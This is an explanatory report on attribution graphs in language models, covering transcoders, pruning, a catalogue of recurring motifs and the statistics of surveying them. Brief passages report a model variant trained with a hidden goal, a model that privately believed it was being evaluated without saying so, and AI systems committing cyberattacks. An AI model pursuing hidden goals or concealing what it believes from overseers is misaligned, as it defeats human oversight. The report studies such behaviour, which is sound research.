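# Recurring Computational Motifs in Attribution Graphs of Language Models

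## What an attribution graph shows, and what a motif in it would be

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps by which a language model produced one output token on one prompt. Its nodes represent the words of the prompt, concepts active inside the model, and candidate outputs. Its edges measure how strongly one node influenced another. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the method in its present form in two companion papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the technique, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model.

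People who trace many attribution graphs notice that some patterns of computation recur on prompts that otherwise have little in common. Such a pattern is called a motif, a term from the study of biological networks. A catalogue of motifs is more useful if its entries are stable categories in the model itself than if they come from the tracing tool or the habits of the person reading the graphs. To judge which is the case, readers need to know how a graph is made.

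### From tokens to features

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs one new token at a time. It first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each layer of the model in turn adds its output to these numbers, and the running total at each position in the sequence is called the residual stream.

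A layer typically has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. An attention head assigns a weight to each earlier position and copies over a transformed version of the information there. These weights are the head's attention pattern. The MLP works within a single position and consists of many simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

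For years, most researchers thought they couldn't explain a model's output by saying what each neuron responds to, because neurons are typically polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation, which Lindsey and colleagues also give, is superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so the concepts cannot each have their own neuron.

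Three papers challenged that view in late 2026. Cammarata (2026), in *Neurons Are Already Clean*, estimated from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), who work with Cammarata at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model adds the same output, "John", on two prompts that look unrelated, one about who wrote the fourth Gospel and one about John the Ripper,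 a password-cracking program.

A reply published soon after, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token for their predictions to stay almost unchanged. Larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. The number matters more than the share for someone reading a graph, because each neuron an explanation requires adds a node.

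The learned units in an attribution graph are called features. They come from a transcoder, a second network that researchers train to reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers. The training penalizes having many features active at once, so only a few are active on any token, and a feature often stands for something people can name, such as the word "digital" or the sport of basketball. Ameisen and colleagues point out that raw neurons can replace features with the rest of the procedure unchanged, although neurons did clearly worse on every measure in their comparison.

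In a cross-layer transcoder each feature belongs to one layer, where it reads the residual stream, and it writes to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. (The features of a per-layer transcoder write only to their own layer.) If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activations of the features there are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ) )

and the transcoder's reconstruction of that layer's MLP output is

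ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) · a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ).

The encoder weights W_enc determine what each feature responds to, and the decoder weights W_dec determine what it adds to each layer. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the true MLP output, summed over layers, plus the sparsity penalty.

Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoders had an average of 88 active features per token for the research model and 235 for Haiku, with reconstruction errors of about 11.5% and 21.7%, respectively. Replacing a model's MLP layers with the transcoder's features gives the replacement model. The best replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on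 50% of a test set. The test was fairly hard because it excluded every token that the original predicted with high confidence. Even so, a replacement that differs from the original this often needs some correction before anyone uses it to explain a particular output.

### Building one graph

Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each MLP's output and its reconstruction, and add that difference back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators at the values the original model computed on that prompt. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the original's output. Freezing these values also makes the effect of one feature on another's input linear, so contributions add up. These properties hold only for that prompt, and Ameisen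 and colleagues compare the corrected model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point but diverges from it elsewhere.

Their worked example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model is unlikely to have memorised its acronym. The graph for this output has four kinds of node:

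- token nodes, one for each token of the prompt;
- feature nodes, each standing for one feature at one position, so that a feature active on two tokens yields two nodes;
- output nodes, for the likeliest next tokens;
- error nodes, which carry the constants that make up for the transcoder's failures. They have outgoing edges and no incoming ones, and nobody can interpret them.

The weight of the edge from a source node s to a target node t is

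A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source on this prompt and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. To obtain w(s→t) one adds up every linear route from what the source writes to what the target reads, including the routes that pass through attention heads with their patterns frozen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Digital" feature has an activation of 4 and that its connection to a feature promoting the letter D has a strength of 0.5. The edge then has a weight of 2. The sum of all the edges into a feature is the input that JumpReLU compares with the feature's threshold, and a negative edge pushes the target down.

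The same two features can have a strong edge between them in one graph and a weak one in another, even though the model's weights haven't changed. The part of w(s→t) that runs straight through the residual stream is fixed across prompts, but the part that runs through attention varies with the attention pattern, and a(s) varies too.

In the acronym graph, three main paths lead from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the output. Each path runs from features for the word, through features that promote its first letter in the right position, to features that promote "DAG". Features that respond to being inside an acronym, or to an N at the start of one, also contribute. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed.

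Freezing attention leaves important information out of the graph. When a text has mentioned Aunt Sally and the word "Aunt" appears again, a model will predict "Sally". Researchers know from very small models that an induction head does this by finding the earlier "Aunt" and copying what followed it. The graph that Ameisen and colleagues traced for such a prompt on Claude 3.5 Haiku shows the earlier "Sally" promoting the later one, but not why the model attended to the earlier one. Induction is among the best-known recurring computations in language models, and a catalogue drawn from these graphs alone would miss how it works.

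Before anyone can read a graph it has to shrink. Edges can run into the millions even on a short prompt. Pruning scores each node by its influence on the output along all paths, however indirect. The procedure takes the absolute values of the edge weights and scales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Calling the resulting matrix N, the total influence of every node on every other is

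N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix and the k-th power of N covers the paths of k steps. Nodes and edges with little influence on the output then drop out. At the default setting this cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

Ameisen and colleagues also vary the pruning threshold for a second acronym prompt. The graph has 55 nodes at the default threshold, 236 at a looser one and 27 at a stricter one. The completeness score, which measures how much of the important nodes' input the remaining features account for, is 0.70 at the default, 0.87 at the looser threshold and 0.58 at the stricter one. A step in a motif can therefore appear at one threshold and be missing at another, so a count of motifs is of little use unless the analyst pruned every graph in the same way.

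Several of the surviving nodes usually play the same role. For example, three features are active on "Digital", and they respond to the word in different cases and contexts. On this prompt, it matters only that the word starts with a D, and all three features influence the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues merge such a group into a supernode by hand, because no automated method they tried covered every grouping they needed. The simplified diagrams in both papers show supernodes, so when two diagrams look alike, some of the similarity may come from the choices of whoever grouped the nodes.

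An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it gives only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test that hypothesis by changing a feature's activation in the original model and measuring the effects. For the acronym, Ameisen and colleagues set the features of each supernode in turn to the negative of their usual values. As the graph predicted, suppressing a word's features suppressed the features for its initial, and suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened those promoting "DA". The test was somewhat lenient because they used the range of layers that gave the largest effect on the output for each supernode and kept the attention patterns fixed throughout. A broader check compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72.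 With this level of agreement, graphs are a sensible guide to which experiments to run, but they are not enough on their own to justify adding a motif to a catalogue.

### Task circuits and motifs

In an older line of research, researchers choose a task, write a dataset of prompts that call for it, and find the task circuit, which is the set of attention heads and other model parts on which performance depends, on average, over the whole dataset. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracked such circuits through 300 billion tokens of training, in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Different attention heads could take over a role during training while the overall algorithm stayed the same, and the algorithms tended to recur across model sizes. This is encouraging for the study of motifs because it suggests that a pattern of computation can outlast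 the particular parts that carry it out. But with this approach, researchers decide which prompts belong together before they look for the circuit.

Both approaches have been applied to one example. Earlier work had found a task circuit in the small model GPT-2 for completing a span of years with a later year. Goodfire then traced an attribution graph for a single prompt of that type, about a war that lasted from 1711 to "17", with the last two digits left for the model to complete. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe the result in a joint report by researchers from five organisations on replicating attribution graphs. One feature was active only when the year ended in a number close to 11, and it promoted larger numbers and suppressed smaller ones. Other features promoted large numbers whatever the input. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which does not help with the task.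 The graph differs from the task circuit partly because many of its features respond to so few inputs. The researchers attribute this narrowness to the way sparse transcoders learn, and suggest tracing a family of prompts to get a more general view.

The joint report calls a single graph an execution trace. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how the model adds numbers in general. A motif is a generalisation over such traces, made by comparing graphs from different prompts.

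Ameisen and colleagues traced two other prompts. In the first, the 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One path starts from "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general. Another starts from the name, promotes basketball and suppresses football. In the second, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path computes the last digit and others compute the approximate size of the sum, and together they give the answer, 95.

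In the graphs for the sum, the basketball prompt and the acronym, separate paths converge on one output. All three therefore match as wiring patterns, meaning arrangements of nodes and edges regardless of what the nodes mean. It is harder to say whether they are the same computation. In the sum and the basketball prompt, each path imposes a condition, and the answer is whatever meets both. The acronym looks more like assembly from parts, with one word supplying each letter. Yet "DAG" is a single token, and a feature that promotes a letter in a certain place also imposes a condition on which token comes next, so the acronym could be grouped with the other two. The graphs do not show which description is right, so anyone cataloguing motifs has to state their criterion for sameness before counting them.

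The direct connection between two features does not depend on the prompt, so in principle researchers could read general mechanisms from the transcoder's weights without comparing graphs. Ameisen and colleagues tried this and found that many of the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games made no sense. Because millions of features share the residual stream, two that are never active together can still have a large weight between them that doesn't affect what the model does, which they call interference. Weighting each connection by how often the two features are active together removed much of the noise, but this correction handles inhibition badly. The weights were easy to read in one narrow domain, the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, once the researchers kept only the features active on at least ten of those sums. Outside such domains, comparing graphs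 is still the practical way to look for motifs.

### The first catalogue

Lindsey and colleagues made the first list of this kind, near the end of their paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its ten entries appear under the heading of commonly observed circuit components and structure. A few are patterns of computation and could be motifs in the sense used here. Others describe wiring, and two may result largely from the method. The observations in the table come from Lindsey and colleagues, but the sorting is this report's interpretation.

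| Entry | What Lindsey and colleagues observed | Best read as |
|---|---|---|
| Default circuits | A response is active by default in some contexts until contrary evidence suppresses it | Pattern of computation |
| Special role for special tokens | New-lines, full stops and other delimiters hold important information | Pattern of computation |
| "Boring" circuits | Many features do something basic, such as marking a prompt as mathematical | Pattern of computation |
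| Confidence reduction features | Late features are active just before a token and yet push against it | Pattern of computation, function unknown |
| Input, abstract and output features | Paths run from token-like features through abstract ones to features that promote outputs | Trait of wiring |
| Convergent paths and shortcuts | One node influences another by several routes of different length | Trait of wiring |
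| Features smeared across positions | One feature is active on many neighbouring tokens, with similar edges on each | Trait of wiring |
| Attention does its work early | Earlier positions keep nodes only in early layers, the last position in all layers | Trait of wiring, partly due to pruning and frozen attention |
| Long-range connections | Edges skip many layers, sometimes from the first layer to the output | Possible product of the method |
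| Context-dependent roles of multifaceted features | A feature stands for a narrow conjunction of concepts, and different facets matter on different prompts | Possible product of the method |

Default circuits are the strongest candidate for a motif because they can be described by how their parts affect one another, without mentioning any task. They are also hard to find. An attribution graph contains only active features, so a default that evidence has suppressed does not appear in it, and the analyst has to suspect that the default exists and add it to the graph.

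Earlier studies that used other methods also support the entry on special tokens. Lindsey and colleagues cite findings that models store information about sentiment on commas and information about dates on the full stops of news headlines, so the tendency is less likely to be an artifact of one transcoder. However, the entry only describes where models store information, and the computations that use this information may have little in common.

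Lindsey and colleagues set the "boring" circuits aside because they do not explain the crux of a behaviour. Examples are the path that promotes sports in general in the basketball graph and the features that promote numbers in general after a sum. Leaving these out is fair in a paper of case studies, but a catalogue of motifs has reason to include them. Lindsey and colleagues say that such features and edges make up a large fraction of a typical graph. Narrowing the output to the right category may well be the most frequent motif, and an analyst who looks only for interesting circuits will leave it out.

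The features that reduce confidence are the least understood. Claude 3.5 Haiku has one that lowers the probability of "Austin" where "Austin" is the likely next word. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence in its output, but they put a question mark after the entry's name. They cannot explain why these features are so common or why they are prominent only in late layers.

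Convergent paths resemble the coherent feedforward loop in biology, in which one element acts on another both directly and through a third. The resemblance is suggestive, but many such loops would exist in a transformer by chance, because any feature can in principle act on any feature in a later layer. Smearing also inflates naive counts. When one feature is active on six neighbouring tokens with similar edges on each, every motif it takes part in is counted six times.

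Long-range connections in an attribution graph may reflect the design of the transcoders rather than the model. In the companion paper, Ameisen and colleagues measured an average path of 2.3 steps from the prompt to the output with cross-layer transcoders, compared with 3.7 with per-layer ones. Lindsey and colleagues say that the cross-layer design makes long edges much more prominent.

Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. If a motif's steps appear as different features on each prompt, software that matches features by identity will miss the motif, and the size of the transcoder will affect which motifs it finds.

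The list also describes frequency without numbers, using "often", "in many cases" and "several instances". It is based on one model and only on graphs that were worth studying. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that only about a quarter of the prompts they tried gave satisfying insight, and they describe their case studies as existence proofs and a biased sample. The ten entries are best read as experienced observers' hypotheses about what a systematic survey would find.

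### Where the practice stands

Such a survey no longer requires access to Anthropic's models. Participants in the Anthropic Fellows programme released Circuit Tracer, a free library that builds attribution graphs for small open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The research group EleutherAI released a second library, Attribute. The website Neuronpedia lets anyone make a graph without setting up software, and users had made more than 7,000 by the time of the joint report. According to that report, the replications reproduced many of the original results, but the mechanisms in small models are often less striking than those in Haiku, and error nodes often block the path an analyst wants to follow. The graphs on Neuronpedia are not a representative sample for a catalogue, because users chose prompts that interested them.

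Anthropic's interpretability team, which invented the method, has moved on to other work. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December 2026, that the team's main aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into components and describing how the components interact. The team now gives more weight to research that can help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes it riskier to rely on reading what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. Another reason is the need to investigate misconduct that AI systems have already committed, including cyberattacks on real people and systems. Google DeepMind's team had announced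 a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described it as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions would be directly useful.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an internal activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from that description. Their tool revealed cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. An auditor can learn from such a description what a model represents at one point in its processing. However, the description has no edges, so it cannot show which representation led to which. A catalogue of motifs still needs graphs and interventions for that.

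## Choosing the prompts and counting the failures

The main result of a systematic survey of motifs is the prevalence of each motif, meaning the share of prompts on which the model uses it. Prevalence depends on the set of prompts, so a poor set can spoil the result. Researchers define this set by choosing a body of text, a token to explain in each passage, and rules for leaving prompts out. They also have to decide, preferably in advance, what counts as a failed graph.

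### From a body of text to a list of prompts

The first choice is which body of text to draw prompts from, because patents, chat logs and computer code call for different computations. To evaluate their method, Ameisen and colleagues drew short sequences at random from the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, after leaving out its books. Their printed examples include patent language about an optical fibre and a fragment of dialogue ending in "Good", where the next word is "luck". Such text suits their 18-layer model, which was trained only to predict text, but it is a poor sample for studying a chat assistant. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found that the features for harmful requests are active mainly in conversations between a human and an assistant, so a survey of patents would rarely include the computation behind a refusal.

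An attribution graph explains a single token, so a passage of 500 tokens could yield 500 graphs. Lindsey and colleagues studied a variant of Haiku with a hidden goal. After listing some law schools, this model tends to add an unrelated civic reminder. Of 50 sampled continuations, 42% mentioned calling the emergency number 9-1-1 and 56% urged the user to vote. The researchers traced the first word after the list, where the subject changes, and found features related to both reminders. A graph for a law school's name would probably have shown ordinary recall.

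A survey needs a rule for choosing which token to explain, so that researchers don't pick tokens because they look interesting. The simplest rule is to draw tokens uniformly at random, but this gives long documents more weight and yields many articles and prepositions. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studied mistakes on standard tests, used a more elaborate rule and explained the earliest token at which a model's answer goes wrong. To find that token, four language models each proposed one, and human annotators checked the cases where at least two agreed. The annotators approved more than 86% of those cases.

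Ameisen and colleagues kept a token only if the model predicted it correctly and with a confidence below 80%, the second condition being there to remove "boring" tokens. They used only 260 prompts for evaluating graphs because graphs take a lot of compute to make. These choices are sensible for testing a tool, but in a survey of motifs the filters would remove every mistake, and with it whatever computation leads a model to invent a fact. They would also remove the model's most confident predictions, which probably include much of its copying of repeated phrases.

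Tan and colleagues did the opposite and studied only mistakes. They began with 926 failures by small Qwen models and kept a case only if replacing the wrong token with one alternative put the answer back on the correct path. The model also had to prefer the wrong token by a logit difference of more than 1, which makes it more than 2.7 times as likely as the alternative. About 196 cases remained, or 21%. The share ranged from 17% for long agentic tasks to 41% for mathematics. Tan and colleagues publish the share for each test, so readers can see that the results describe only mistakes that a single token can repair.

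The remaining decision is how to count failures, and its timing matters. If an analyst cannot interpret a graph, tries a similar prompt instead, and records only the second prompt, the failure is left out of the denominator. The analyst can prevent this by writing down the list of prompts and the criterion for a readable graph before tracing anything, and then keeping every prompt on the list regardless of the result.

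The criterion for calling a graph readable should not mention motifs. If analysts call a graph readable because it contains a familiar motif, their definition will make motifs common in readable graphs. A usable criterion might require that labelled supernodes connect the prompt to the output and carry at least half of the influence on it, and that a second analyst working alone arrives at the same account.

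Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they did not preregister their hypotheses or make a blinded comparison. They did choose feature labels and supernodes before measuring the effects of interventions, and they tried to run those experiments only after settling on a case. This makes each case more credible, because they could not easily fit their explanation to the experimental results, but it doesn't show how many prompts they abandoned.

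### What the existing samples stand for

| Sample | How prompts got in | What it can stand for | Record of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case studies by Lindsey and colleagues | Chosen because the graphs revealed something | The cases themselves | A rough overall estimate |
| Random prompts of Ameisen and colleagues | Random draw from the Pile without books, then two filters | Correct but not very confident predictions of one small model | Scores for how much the features explain, not a count of readable graphs |
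| Neuronpedia graphs | Users typed them in | What users wanted to trace | None: the total counts graphs made, not graphs understood |
| Test failures of Tan and colleagues | All failures on one test and random subsets of three others, then filters | Mistakes that one token can repair | Counts at each stage |

Only the random prompts that Ameisen and colleagues collected for another purpose come close to what a survey of motifs needs. They wrote a second set by hand to exercise basic abilities, with prompts such as "5 + 3 =" and "Zagreb:Croatia :: Copenhagen:". A catalogue based on that set would contain plenty of arithmetic and factual lookup because the researchers wrote prompts that call for them.

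The Neuronpedia collection is much larger, with more than 7,000 graphs by August 2025, but users did not choose its prompts at random. Many probably began with well-known examples, such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. If a motif appeared in 20% of 7,000 independently drawn graphs, the usual 95% margin of error would be about one percentage point. Applying that margin here would be misleading, because it covers only random sampling error and not bias in the choice of prompts. The collection is therefore useful for finding new motifs but not for estimating how common they are.

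We can't estimate prevalence in transcoder graphs from Tan and colleagues' sample either, because the nodes in their graphs are whole hidden states (all the numbers at one position and layer) and the edges come from relevance propagation, a method that passes a score backwards through the network. Their way of sorting cases is still worth copying. They recorded whether a map of influential prompt words explained each mistake, only the attribution graph did, or neither did. On three of the tests, the map was enough in most cases. Mathematics had the highest share of cases passing the filters, but a substantial share of its cases remained unexplained even with the graph. In one of these, the model wrote a wrong digit while working out 1.0175 to the twentieth power.

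### When only a quarter of graphs can be read

Lindsey and colleagues report a success rate of about a quarter, which is a rough estimate. They chose the prompts themselves, so the rate on random text could be quite different. If the figure is accurate, it has a large effect on any catalogue of motifs.

Suppose that someone traces 100 random prompts, can read 25 of the graphs, and finds a certain motif in 5 of those. The motif's prevalence among readable graphs is 5/25, or 20%. Among all 100 prompts it could be as low as 5%, if none of the 75 unreadable graphs hides the motif, or as high as 80%, if all of them do. In general, with n graphs traced, r readable and k sightings,

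k/n ≤ prevalence in the sample ≤ (k + n − r)/n.

The upper limit assumes that a readable graph always shows the motif when it is there. If it sometimes doesn't, for instance because pruning removed a step, the true figure could be higher than this limit.

The gap between the limits equals the share of unreadable graphs, here 75 percentage points, and tracing 10,000 prompts would not narrow it. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. The motif appeared in 5 of the 25 readable prompts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 41% for readable prompts alone.

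To choose a value between the limits, one has to know how often a graph is readable when the motif is present. Call this probability q. Five sightings in 100 prompts then imply

prevalence = 0.05 / q.

If 25% of graphs with the motif are readable, the same share as for graphs in general, the prevalence is 20%. If all of them are readable, the prevalence is 5%, and if only one in sixteen is, the prevalence is 80%. Reporting 20% for all prompts therefore assumes that graphs with the motif are as likely to be readable as graphs in general.

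This assumption is probably wrong for several motifs. Ameisen and colleagues traced a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph linked the answer "B" to a feature that marks tokens after "(b)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer, because that depended on attention. In another case, the model refused an obfuscated request to write malware. Almost every node on the obfuscated words was an error node, so they could not trace the source of the refusal. Readable graphs will therefore underrepresent motifs that depend on attention, unusual text or the suppression of a default, and overrepresent lookups with clearly labelled steps.

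A missing motif can also be ambiguous even when the rest of the graph is clear. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. For the other poems, they could not tell whether the model had not planned or the transcoder lacked the features.

One way to narrow the limits is to draw a few unreadable graphs at random and work much harder on them. The joint report by Lindsey and colleagues mentions a proposed extension that accounts for attention, which may help, as may interventions on suspected features. Suppose an analyst draws 15 of the 75 unreadable graphs, resolves them all and finds the motif in 3. That scales up to an estimated 15 sightings among the 75, for a total of 20 in 100. This happens to match the rate among readable graphs, but it now rests on evidence about the unreadable ones. An estimate from 15 graphs is rough, and it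 works only if the analyst draws them at random instead of picking the promising ones.

### How many graphs a survey needs

If a motif is present and visible in a share p of independently drawn prompts, the chance of missing it in all of n graphs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one sighting, n has to be at least

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For a motif in 1% of prompts, this gives 299 graphs if every graph is readable. If only a quarter are readable, and readability is independent of the motif, the motif is visible in only 0.25% of graphs and the number rises to 1,197. The last column of the table assumes that the motif itself makes graphs hard to read, so that only one in twenty of the graphs containing it is readable.

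| Motif present in | All graphs readable | A quarter readable, independent of the motif | One in twenty readable when the motif is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of prompts | 29 | 119 | 598 |
| 5% | 59 | 239 | 1,197 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,197 | 5,990 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 11,982 | 59,914 |

These numbers are only large enough to find a motif once. To estimate a prevalence of about 20% to within 5 percentage points, a survey needs around 250 readable graphs, which means tracing about 1,000 if a quarter are readable. At the same rate, the 260 random prompts of Ameisen and colleagues would yield about 65 readable graphs. That is enough for a 95% chance of seeing a given motif if it occurs in at least 4.5% of readable graphs, but the survey could easily miss rarer ones.

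Labour is the main obstacle. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained analyst usually understands the overall picture of a graph within one or two hours when the method works. At that rate, 1,200 graphs would take 1,200 to 2,400 hours, or roughly one person's working year. Software that labels and groups features could greatly reduce this time, but it introduces its own errors.

Finding no examples of a motif still puts an upper bound on its prevalence. If a motif appears in none of 100 readable graphs, its prevalence among readable prompts is below about 3% with 95% confidence, because a motif with a prevalence of 3% would be absent from all 100 less than 5% of the time. The bound does not cover unreadable prompts, so if those 100 graphs came from 400 traced ones, the motif could still be present in all the other 300.

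The arithmetic also holds only if the prompts are independent. Ten tokens from the same article share a subject and often activate the same features. With a hypothetical correlation of 0.2 between tokens of one article, 300 graphs from 30 articles give about as much information as 107 independent graphs. Taking one token per article avoids this problem.

An analyst who discovers a motif while reading a sample of graphs should not count it in that same sample. Among the many patterns in a few hundred graphs, some will look frequent by chance, and the analyst is most likely to notice those. It is safer to define motifs on half the prompts and count them on the other half.

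### Filters that act after tracing

Even a perfect list of prompts can produce a skewed catalogue, because analysts choose which readable graphs to pursue and which parts to describe. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, set the "boring" circuits aside. In the companion paper, Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of an output their highlighted subgraphs explain, because those subgraphs leave out boring but necessary parts. For future work, they suggest comparing a family of related prompts and ignoring the features that all of them share. That would help isolate what is special about one prompt, but it would exclude the most widespread computations.

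Researchers can also build this preference into software. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model sort features into supernodes. They instructed it to put features for prepositions, punctuation and sentence structure in an "Ungrouped" pile, and they prohibited grammatical groups in the first pass. They then used a second model's ratings of interestingness to narrow 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text to ten for human review, and presented two in the paper. This is a reasonable way to find something worth studying, but it would be a very poor way to estimate prevalence, because the next word in ordinary text is often a preposition or an article, and predicting it may depend mostly on grammar.

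Selective reporting can make a rare motif look common. Suppose that 1,000 readable graphs contain a striking motif 20 times and a dull one 500 times. If analysts write up half of the striking cases and 1% of the dull ones, readers will see ten examples of the striking motif and five of the dull one. The striking motif would then look twice as common as the dull one, when it is 25 times rarer.

Publication adds another selection effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists cherry-picking among the problems of current evaluation and says that papers often report carefully selected examples or abilities on which a method does well. Journals and conferences have little interest in a paper about 75 graphs that nobody could interpret. Anyone who compiles a catalogue from published case studies inherits all of these selection effects without knowing how strong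 each one was.

They may also inherit results that don't hold up. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) checked interpretability research by running its code as well as reading its claims. Over 90% of the tasks had at least one reproducibility failure. Many of these failures came from trouble loading models or setting up software, which does not make a finding false. But the checks also found unreliable effect sizes and conclusions drawn from too few results. A catalogue should include a motif only after someone has traced it again, and it should count the attempts that failed.

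### What a single case supports

Lindsey and colleagues defend case studies by arguing that the hardest part of understanding a model is often guessing what to test. Models may develop mechanisms that nobody anticipates, and a graph can suggest one even when researchers have no prior hypothesis. When they studied rhyme, for example, they expected the model to improvise the last word of a line, but they found candidate rhymes already active before the line began. They compare their method to a microscope, whose value depends on what people discover with it. In the joint report, Lindsey and colleagues liken such open-ended observation to the cataloguing of finch beaks that helped inspire the theory of evolution.

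The defence is sound for claims that a mechanism exists. One well-tested case is enough to show that a model can use a mechanism and to refute the claim that it never does. It also gives later researchers something definite to look for. Such discoveries don't require a representative sample, and surveying random prompts would be a slow way to make them. But a claim that a mechanism is common, or is the model's usual method, needs a denominator, the number of cases examined. Microscopes can help with this too if someone counts systematically. To estimate the number of cells in a blood sample, a technician counts every cell in chosen squares of a ruled grid, whether or not it looks interesting.

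In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) uses terms from the social sciences to distinguish idiographic research, which characterises an individual case, from nomothetic research, which seeks general laws. Trott argues that interpretability researchers seek general laws but study particular models without saying which population those models represent. His main concern is generalising from one model to another, and he notes that generalising across prompts would add a further dimension. A catalogue of motifs has both problems because it is usually based on a few prompts in one model.

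Generalising from a few cases is sometimes reasonable, depending on what the claim is about. Trott tested this on attention heads that attend to the previous token, using four sizes of the Pythia model and nine training runs per size, each with a different random starting point. These heads emerged after roughly 2 billion tokens of training in all the runs, but their position in the network varied much more. A single run could therefore have been used to predict the timing in another run quite well, but not the layer.

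Trott also suggests that these heads were a promising candidate because knowing the previous token helps predict almost any next token. The same reasoning can guide expectations about motifs. Narrowing the output to the right category should help on most prompts, so finding it in a few graphs gives fair reason to expect it in many others. Planning a rhyme helps only with verse, so finding it in a poem gives much less reason to expect planning in a legal contract. These expectations can help researchers decide where to look next, but a survey can still prove them wrong.

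### What to report with a catalogue

Readers can judge the frequencies in a catalogue if its compilers report:

- the model, the body of text, and the rules for drawing passages and choosing the token to explain;
- each filter and the number of prompts it removed;
- when they fixed the list of prompts, the criterion for a readable graph and the definition of each motif, and whether they counted motifs on fresh prompts;
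- how many graphs they traced, how many they could read, and why the others failed (attention, error nodes, suspected inactive features or sheer complexity);
- for each motif, the number of sightings, its share of readable graphs, and the lowest and highest prevalence possible among all prompts;
- which "boring" computations they counted and which they left out;
- which examples came from the survey and which from hand-picked case studies.

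## Grouping features into steps that can be compared

Even a well-chosen sample of graphs is hard to compare directly. After pruning, the graph for a short prompt often still has hundreds of features, and many of them change between prompts even when the computation seems to be the same. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) compared graphs for questions about the capitals of different US states. On average, two graphs shared 54% of their combined features in early layers but only 29% in late layers, where features tend to be specific to one answer. Analysts therefore merge features into supernodes and compare those, so how they group features strongly affects which motifs they find.

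### Grouping by hand

An analyst who groups features by hand usually works backwards from the output, reading the text on which each feature is most active, noting which tokens it promotes, and grouping features that seem to play the same role. This takes one to two hours per graph. According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, users of the site build a smaller graph from their hypotheses about the model and can then steer its supernodes, which means raising or lowering their activations. Because the hypothesis comes first, the groups partly reflect what the analyst expected to find.

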